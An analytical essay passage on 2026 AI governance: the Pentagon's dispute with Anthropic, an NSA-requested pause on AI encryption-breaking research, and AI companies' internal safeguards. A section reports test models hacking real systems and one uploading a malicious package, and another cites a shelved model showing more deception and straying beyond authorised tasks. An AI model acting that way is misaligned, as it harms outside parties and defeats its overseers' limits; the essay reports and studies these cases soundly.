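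Amodei also said things that help the Pentagon's case. Officers had told him that losing Claude would set them back six months, a year or perhaps longer, and a defence ministry that depends so heavily on one supplier has good reason to worry about the supplier's conditions. He also said that, as far as Anthropic knew, nobody using Claude had run into either limit. He meant that the limits barely hindered the military, but it also follows that the two sides were arguing mainly about who had the right to set limits, and that either could have backed down without any immediate effect on operations.

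Refusing to sell becomes more like governing as the customer runs out of alternatives. After Pfizer and other manufacturers all refused to sell drugs for executions, several states struggled to carry them out and turned to other drugs or methods. Many people would welcome that result, but the companies had together obstructed a policy that elected legislatures had chosen. In February 2026 the Pentagon had another supplier within hours, and Anthropic offered to keep its service running during the change, so Anthropic was refusing a sale. The same two limits would have been harder to defend as a refusal to sell if Anthropic had owned the only capable model, or if every leading company had agreed to impose them.

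It also matters that Anthropic stated its limits openly, in a contract that the customer could read and decline. A company that accepted the Pentagon's terms but secretly trained its model to do surveillance work badly would be controlling military policy. Even with a good motive, it would be claiming a right to govern. The government later described a similar danger in court.

### Two courts, two answers

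The government had issued designations against Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged them in two courts. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's other designation, two to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On October 13, according to The Next Web, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

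The security argument is a serious one, because an AI company can change how a model behaves, and a commander needs to know that the software won't start refusing instructions in the middle of an operation. But OpenAI and Google can change their models too, so if that ability alone makes a company a risk, the Pentagon should worry about all of its AI suppliers. If Anthropic was a special risk because it had said which uses it opposed, the case against it rests on its speech. The Pentagon could also have dealt with the problem more directly by requiring a fixed version of the model and testing it.

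The government's conduct further weakens its argument. The Cairo Review describes reports from early June that the NSA was using Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model, to help find vulnerabilities in Chinese networks. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which considered Anthropic a threat to its supply chain. An orderly withdrawal from Anthropic's products might explain some continued use, but it is harder to explain why the agency would rely on the company for such a sensitive tool.

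The rulings do not necessarily contradict each other, because officials can have a genuine security concern and also want to punish a critic. But the California ruling is strong evidence for the malign version of the insider argument's third premise, because the court found that American officials had violated the Constitution to punish an AI company for what it said.

The ruling also came from a court, which is an outside institution. Anthropic stated its position publicly and asked judges to enforce the law against another branch of the government, rather than keeping its decisions secret or claiming a general right to make them. Anyone who cites this case as proof that "government" cannot be trusted has to account for the fact that a court, which is part of the government, sided with Anthropic.

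However, the protection was slow and incomplete. One designation was still in force nearly nine months after Hegseth's announcement. Anthropic could afford to wait because its revenue was growing very quickly, whereas a start-up with one large government contract might have given in before the three days were up. This is a good reason to narrow the grounds for such designations and speed up appeals, but a much weaker reason to let Anthropic alone decide whether a model that could help make a pathogen is safe to release, a decision the Pentagon had never asked to make.

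### What the companies found in encryption

Encryption uses mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a reasonable time without the key. As AI models became better at mathematics, researchers began to use them on these problems. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the Trump administration had been discussing the results privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, that they were making progress much faster than expected. The companies had not broken the encryption that people rely on, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

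The public learned of this on December 2, when the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The three bodies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their switch to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is meant to withstand quantum computers. It warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages, hoping to read them later.

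Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and five other technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, supported the move. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto that such a warning was "quite rare".

The official statements did not quite match. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that a notice signed only by the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. A threat can be significant without being immediate or widespread, so both statements could be true, but readers could not tell how worried to be. Bitcoin lost more than a fifth of its value, according to Wheatley's *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (2026).

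On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The companies said they had reported them promptly, restricted access to the findings and consulted officials closely on "what to disclose and when". They named no affected algorithm and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

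Withholding the method is easy to defend, since a thief could use it, but the companies also withheld the dates, so no outsider can check whether they reported the flaws promptly. The best public clue to how serious the findings are may be the companies' changes to their own systems. They had planned to move to post-quantum cryptography over several years, and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. A presidential order from June gives federal agencies until 2030 to protect encryption keys on their most important systems, and until 2035 to finish the whole job. The companies, which know exactly what they found, are moving much faster than the official timetable requires, though the dates are not directly comparable because agencies have far more old equipment to replace.

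### Who paused, and when

Several news outlets report that the NSA asked companies to pause their research on breaking encryption, but the reports differ on the details. The fullest account is Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story citing two unnamed people. They said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. One said Anthropic had been waiting since October, and both said Google's work had largely stopped in November.

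The date of OpenAI's pause is less clear. On November 30 The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that the company's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had "recently" told staff to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography. Wheatley puts the pause in November. He also dates the NSA's order to just before the December 2 warning, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier pauses he describes in the same article. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* story that placed the request some weeks before December. VandeHei says it is unclear whether all the companies complied.

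Anthropic and OpenAI don't mention a pause in their joint statement. Anthropic also published papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of some post-quantum systems, at the end of November, when it had supposedly been pausing for a month or more. It may have finished them earlier, or the pause may have covered only attacks on the encryption now in wide use. Most likely, Anthropic stopped in October and the other two followed in November, but this account relies on sources whom nobody outside the newsrooms can identify or question.

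On December 6, Reuters reported that the NSA was considering much broader restrictions. People in the AI industry might need government security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography. The NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking result, and companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how the government would impose them or which agency would enforce them.

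### Whether the research should stop

VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work and build on it. That is a strong argument for some secrecy, because nobody can take back a stolen method of breaking codes. The companies largely decide for themselves how well to protect their computers. If their security fails, people who have never used an AI model could have their bank details or medical records exposed.

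Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a podcast that officials had "correctly" claimed the right to decide how companies do this research and who gets to see the results. He called encryption "a little bit of special case" because the government has such a strong interest in it. That interest does not by itself give the government legal authority over encryption, but Altman's comments show that one of the most prominent insiders does not believe insiders should keep every critical decision.

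Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the restrictions would fail because foreign companies could do the same research. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, and Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause. That would be about two-thirds of the American lead, though the lead in code-breaking may differ from the lead in general ability.

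Anthropic and OpenAI made a related objection. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. People trust an encryption system because many experts have tried to break it and failed. If only adversaries keep trying, everyone else will learn of a weakness when someone exploits it.

These objections are stronger against permanent restrictions than against a short pause. A few months of silence can protect people if they use the time to replace vulnerable systems, and on December 2 the NSA told them which replacements to use. Requiring security clearances would do more lasting damage. American AI companies employ many foreign researchers, who would need exemptions or have to leave the work to others. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers might even be forbidden to see their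 own results. A clearance requirement would be the strictest American limit on cryptography since the government failed to control it in the 1990s.

The NSA is a competent judge of these findings, but it still has the conflict of interest it had in the 1970s, because a newly discovered weakness is useful to its codebreakers as well as its defenders. Soghoian told Reuters, as Wheatley quotes him, that "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". An agency that saw every discovery first could warn the public about some weaknesses and keep others for spying.

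To its credit, the NSA did warn the public this time, and VandeHei says it did so sooner than even the companies expected. But only the NSA and the companies know whether the warning covered everything they had discussed. Sending each finding at the same time to an agency that does no spying, such as the one that sets federal encryption standards, would make it harder for the NSA to keep a dangerous weakness secret.

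### A review that nobody has announced

The most surprising claim in VandeHei's article is that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knows and "occasionally slows" them. He adds that "the administration has rejected or pulled back several models", and likens the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

If this is true, the federal government already has something close to a veto over frontier AI, which Congress has tried for years to create without success. But the evidence is thin, because VandeHei names no source, model or date, and he attributes the rejections to the administration without saying that the NSA made them. A company might also have agreed to delay a release after a private conversation, in which case "rejected" would be too strong.

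Other evidence makes some version of the claim plausible. The Cairo Review explains that an executive order in June set up a voluntary 30-day process in which companies give the government access to frontier models before release and officials run classified tests, but did not require licenses for the models. Several AI executives reportedly came to believe that the government expected early access whether or not the rules required it.

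The restriction on Fable 5 that month shows how such a review can work. According to Anthropic, officials believed they had learned of a way around the model's safeguards. They gave the company no evidence or specifics. Amazon's cloud business, which hosts AI models, had reportedly alerted them. Anthropic thought the problem was too limited to justify broad restrictions. According to the Cairo Review's analysis, cloud providers, AI companies, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvised a decision, and it remained unclear who had the authority to make it.

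VandeHei calls the NSA's involvement "smart, proactive thinking" and writes that the agency is the only one in the federal government with the technical skill and staff to test the best models. That seems unfair to CAISI's testers, but the NSA has far more people and money. It could well be the most capable overseer of AI in the US government.

Secrecy makes that capability hard to assess and easy to misuse. In the earlier worked example, the value of a government check depended on how many unsafe systems it stopped and how many safe ones it blocked. Outsiders cannot estimate either number when a review's decisions are secret. A company that thinks a decision is wrong may be unable to say so publicly, and a rival cannot find out whether officials treated both companies the same way. The NSA has also reportedly used Mythos for its own operations, so the agency may want to use a model while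 judging whether others can have it.

Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a public account of why officials blocked a model could show people how to misuse it. But the government could, without helping attackers, publish how many models it has delayed, for how long and under what law. It could also give the company written reasons and let judges with security clearances hear an appeal.

### An open quarrel and a quiet agreement

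| | The Pentagon and Anthropic | The NSA and the AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| What officials wanted | Use of Claude for any lawful purpose | A pause in AI research on breaking encryption, and perhaps a first look at later results |
| How they pressed for it | A three-day deadline, then a supply-chain-risk label | Private requests |
| Legal basis | Two laws on supply-chain risks | None made public |
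| What the companies did | Anthropic refused and sued, while OpenAI signed | They reported their findings, and at least some paused |
| What outsiders can examine | Public statements and two court rulings | Official warnings, a joint statement and reports from unnamed people |

Congress decided neither matter. Hegseth used supply-chain laws to win an argument over surveillance and weapons, which those laws do not address. The NSA seems to have relied on the companies' willingness to cooperate. Amodei had said that Congress should settle the limits on military AI, but gave no date for Anthropic to stop setting its own. The NSA has not said publicly when its restrictions would end, which court could overrule them, or who outside the executive branch sees its evidence.

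The Pentagon dispute was uglier but left a better record. Anthropic refused in public, so judges heard both sides, and anyone can read their decisions and disagree. The encryption request may well have been the wiser use of power, but it caused so much less conflict that nobody has tested it in court.

The quarrel may also have influenced the agreement. By October every AI company had seen Anthropic penalized after it refused another part of the Defense Department, and an appeals court had just let the penalty stand. The companies might have taken a request from the NSA as close to an order. There is no direct evidence that they paused out of fear, and they had good reasons of their own to be careful with code-breaking research. But once officials have shown that they will punish a refusal, outsiders can no longer take a company's agreement as evidence that the request was reasonable.

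Members of Congress with security clearances could question both the NSA and the companies in private. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had that kind of access to the government's nuclear secrets, and it helped keep the accident study from the public. Cleared legislators would be a useful check on the NSA only if some of them were willing to disagree with it.

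## How AI companies' own safeguards have held

The insider argument depends on insiders restraining themselves even when that means losing money or a lead over their rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted that good intentions might fail, and each gave a separate body some power over its executives. Meta has no such body, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of its shareholder votes, so he can replace any director who tries to stop him.

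### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It later set up a business to raise money, but the nonprofit's board controlled the business and owed its duty to the mission, not to investors. On November 17, 2023, four of the board's six members dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many of them also stood to gain from a planned sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left, as Stokel-Walker recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026).

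An independent review found that OpenAI's directors fired Altman because they no longer trusted him, not because they were worried about AI safety. The two reasons are hard to separate, since Helen Toner, one of the directors, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The directors also explained their decision so badly that staff had little reason to take their side.

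OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not stop his staff from doing the same work at Microsoft. A government order to halt a dangerous project could have covered Microsoft too. The episode also weakens the hope that employees will restrain their leaders by threatening to resign, because OpenAI's staff used that threat to protect Altman from the board that was supposed to restrain him.

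### What two attorneys general required

OpenAI later wanted a structure that would attract more investment. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor, told Stokel-Walker that under the company's earlier proposals, the nonprofit would mainly have handed out grants and had little real control over the business. But OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, not to object.

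In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI's restructuring go ahead on conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the business and can appoint or remove all of its directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's safety thresholds. On safety questions, the directors of the business may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.

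OpenAI's safeguards are therefore stronger than the company first proposed, because elected officials insisted. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, and Aprill said "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. So does Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, though he also observes the commercial board without a vote. At least one director is far from complacent, since Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, as Forbes Australia reported.

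Altman or someone he designates still normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after advice from an internal group. The committee has to notice a bad decision and step in.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders were OpenAI insiders who left because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with a technology as powerful as AI, according to former employees interviewed by Nolan (2026) for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. Personal conflicts also played a part.

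The founders made Anthropic a public benefit corporation but thought this was not enough. That legal form lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them directly accountable to anyone besides shareholders, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains. So in 2023 the company created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company. A special class of shares gives the trust its power over the board, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

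Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) estimates that the company kept about $117 billion from the listing and a private sale. The table shows who controls what after the listing, based on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for investors, and on accounts of the final version.

| Who | Power | Main limit |
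|---|---|---|
| The trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors, though one seat needs further approval | No authority over strategy or daily management |
| The seven co-founders | One shared share with 50.1% of general votes, enough to elect the other three directors | The share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days |
| Public and other ordinary shareholders | The remaining 49.9% of general votes | Cannot outvote the founders when the founders agree |
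| Amazon, Google and other business partners | A share of the profits, and rights under their own contracts | No general vote |

If most of the founders cannot agree, their share is voted in the same proportions as the ordinary shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

The listing left the trust's majority in place but gave the founders more power over the rest of the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that before the listing, common shareholders elected two directors and investors with preferred shares elected a third. The founders can now choose all three. Dario Amodei reportedly owns only about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Without the special share, he and his co-founders could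 therefore have lost control to investors.

In a document for investors, Anthropic justified the arrangement by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (quoted in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*). This is close to the insider argument. The founders have a reasonable case, since shareholders who want quick profits could pressure a company into carelessness, and each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their shares. But the arrangement also prevents shareholders who think the company is being reckless from voting the founders out.

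#### How independent the trustees are

Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose their own successors. They must notify the board's nominating committee in advance, but this doesn't give the committee a veto. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee, and the founders were involved in choosing the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", the same worry Dahl had about guardians.

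The four trustees in October 2026 were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. All are accomplished and have reputations to protect, which should make them harder to pressure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks they look like a body for good corporate governance and not for AI safety. He also reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

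Anthropic kept the terms of its trust secret until shortly before its listing, as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) complained. Securities regulation led Anthropic to publish the agreement when it filed to sell shares, three years after it created the trust as its main internal safeguard.

The agreement also limits who can enforce it. Rohan Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that outside shareholders can sue only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. The trustees, the company and the founders' entity can also enforce the agreement, but people who own no shares and might be harmed by a dangerous model cannot.

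#### Who can stop a release

The trustees' main power is to replace directors, but by the time they replace those who allowed a bad release, the harm may be done. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has assessed a model's risks adequately. The board and the trust must both approve only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic would add little to the risk other AI systems already pose. Requiring approval in that case is sensible, because every company in a race can make that claim. For other releases, Frazier saw nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires management to defer to the board.

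Sharma suggests that investors ask what a 90-day delay would cost. Zinner reports that Anthropic had about $70.7 billion in contractual payments due in the year after September 30, and that nearly all of its longer-term commitments were for computing. Spread evenly, the payments due that year come to roughly $17 billion every 90 days. The company could cover that several times over with the money it raised in November, even with no revenue. So it can afford to stop for a while, but it is harder to know whether executives would accept losing customers to a rival.

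### Models the companies held back

Both companies have held back a model they could have sold. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but restricted access because of its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, selected organisations could use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. Anthropic chose this limited release to defenders without waiting for a regulator, and a good regulator would probably have wanted the same.

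*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, examined the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. The danger was therefore more than marketing, though a company also gains prestige by announcing a model too powerful to sell. Anthropic's restraint lasted about two months. On June 9 it put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

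OpenAI made its decision later in development, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra in September ahead of a planned October release. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

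A delay of several weeks is a serious disadvantage when rivals release new models every few months, so the decision is good evidence that OpenAI's safety tests can affect its plans. It is weaker evidence that self-restraint is enough, because OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided when the next model had passed. The government may also have influenced the decision, if VandeHei is right that officials had secretly rejected or pulled back several models. And neither company has had to give up a capability permanently, which might one day be necessary if the insiders' worst fears come true.

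### Tests that reached real systems

During the same months, models that companies were testing broke into real computer systems. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own. Testers had told Claude models that the network they were attacking was simulated, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

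In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done. In a milder letter to Congress, the company wrote that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals, but it later walked the letter back, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

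CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed one of its models hacked another company during a test. By September, Google had confirmed that Gemini had got into the systems of three companies, according to The Indian Express.

The companies deserve credit for disclosing embarrassing failures. But four companies that each employ some of the world's best security engineers made similar mistakes within a few months. Each had presumably thought its testing was safe, so all four missed the same kind of risk. A government tester might not have done better, because Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar accident that July.

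The incidents also happened before release, when most of the safeguards described above hardly apply. For example, a committee's power to halt a launch doesn't stop a model from attacking outsiders while it is still inside the laboratory.

### Promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models before release, let outsiders look for weaknesses, protect their weights from theft and report publicly on what the models could do. The promises were to last until regulations covering the same issues took effect.

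*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on how well they had kept those commitments, using a detailed rubric and each company's public disclosures. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. A firm with excellent security would score zero if it kept its measures secret, and it may have good reason to, since publishing them in detail could help thieves. But outsiders can't tell that firm from one with poor security, so the promise gives them little reassurance. A high score doesn't guarantee that safeguards will hold, either. OpenAI led the ranking, and about a year later its models broke out of a closed research environment.

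Companies can also change promises that they find hard to keep. Anthropic's original safety policy committed it to stop if it could not make its models safe enough. The third version, published in 2026, dropped the unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about the risks. By then, the commitment was becoming more likely to matter. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He may be right that a lone pause would only let someone less careful take the lead, but Anthropic knew about its competitors when it made the commitment.

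### When lawmakers propose outside control

In 2024 California's legislature considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write and follow safety plans. An early version would have created a new state agency and let the attorney general sue a careless developer before any harm occurred.

In July Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill only if legislators changed it. It wanted them to drop the agency and rely mostly on penalising companies after a catastrophe, because it thought nobody yet knew enough to write good detailed rules. That worry was fair, but punishing a company afterwards is a poor remedy for irreversible harm, which is the reason insiders give for taking AI so seriously.

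Legislators made many of the changes. In August Amodei told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said Anthropic was not certain of this. OpenAI opposed the bill the same day, arguing that Congress should regulate frontier AI and that a state law could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, replied that it would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever its engineers lived, and that OpenAI had not criticised any of its provisions. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

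The year before, Altman had asked the Senate for a federal agency that would license powerful models. He may have sincerely preferred one national rule to fifty state rules. But Congress was nowhere near passing one, so in practice OpenAI was arguing for no binding rule. Rejecting every available institution while praising one that does not exist is one sign of rationalization.

Anthropic then supported California's 2025 law, SB 53, which relies more on transparency. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version than the one that passed, when doing so was politically risky.

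#### The leaked draft bill

In 2026 Anthropic shared a draft federal bill with Congress, and somebody leaked it. Mowshowitz describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some respects and weaker in others. It would have overridden significant parts of state law. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who campaigns for AI safety legislation, complained that some of its language seemed designed to prevent states from blocking dangerous AI systems. He also thought it set an enormously high bar for federal officials who wanted to block a model.

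A federal veto can be too narrow to do much good. In the earlier worked example, a government that wrongly vetoed 5% of safe systems caught about 19% of unsafe ones. On the same assumptions, a government that could wrongly veto only 0.1% of safe systems would catch about 1% of unsafe ones. If the draft limited vetoes nearly that strictly, the public would have given up state protection for almost nothing. Mowshowitz thought the draft was not clearly better than passing no law.

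Amodei answered Calvin publicly. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the bill better and took responsibility, but argued that a company making many decisions will get some wrong. That argument would be more convincing if the mistake had gone against the company's interests. Still, he engaged with a critic in detail, and wrote that "strong antibodies against corporate power are a healthy feature of a free society".

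### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026 both companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic went first, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

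OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026) says that they publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This is a real concession, because the evaluators can see problems that would never reach a published safety report. METR has also shown that it will disagree with its hosts. Mowshowitz notes that METR questioned the method behind a risk report even though it agreed that the risk was low. Readers may still struggle to tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an awkward result, so it would help if evaluators could always say when they objected to a redaction.

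Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. METR's staff have similar access but less power. A bank does not choose its examiners and cannot dismiss them, and their agency can order the bank to change its practices. The AI companies chose their evaluators and set the terms, and the evaluators can inspect and publish but have no veto. Even so, six people with passes and a right to publish are a much better check than the auditors whom polluting plants hired in Gujarat.

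### Safety advocates who broke with Anthropic

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to call for a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful AI without human direction. One was Jacob Coxon, who had resigned as an Anthropic researcher in September over safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now helps run a group that sets standards for AI companies, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

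Adler was reporting other people's opinions, and nobody has counted how many researchers share them. Three former Anthropic employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had sometimes struggled to keep its safety culture as it grew to more than 5,000 employees. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had tried "to create a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision.

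Amodei gave a fuller defence in his answer to Calvin, listing things Anthropic had done at a commercial cost, including its strict safeguards against biological weapons, the delay to Mythos, its refusal to sell to Chinese companies and its quarrel with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial, but he thinks other considerations forced the company to act as it did in several cases.

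The two sides disagree more about Anthropic's strategy than about its sincerity. Amodei thinks a careful company can raise standards across the industry, and that it has far more influence if its models are among the best. Calvin's complaints include $500 billion in deals for computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei called these ordinary business, and on his theory they may even help safety by keeping Anthropic at the frontier.

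But this theory can justify almost any acceleration, and a rival with the same opinion of itself can use it too. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic told investors in the prospectus that it would fall behind its competitors unless it succeeded in using AI to improve AI. Anthropic has also proposed that developers slow the pace of frontier AI. It will admit evaluators regardless of what others do, but it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. A government could require Anthropic's rivals to slow down, which Anthropic cannot do itself.
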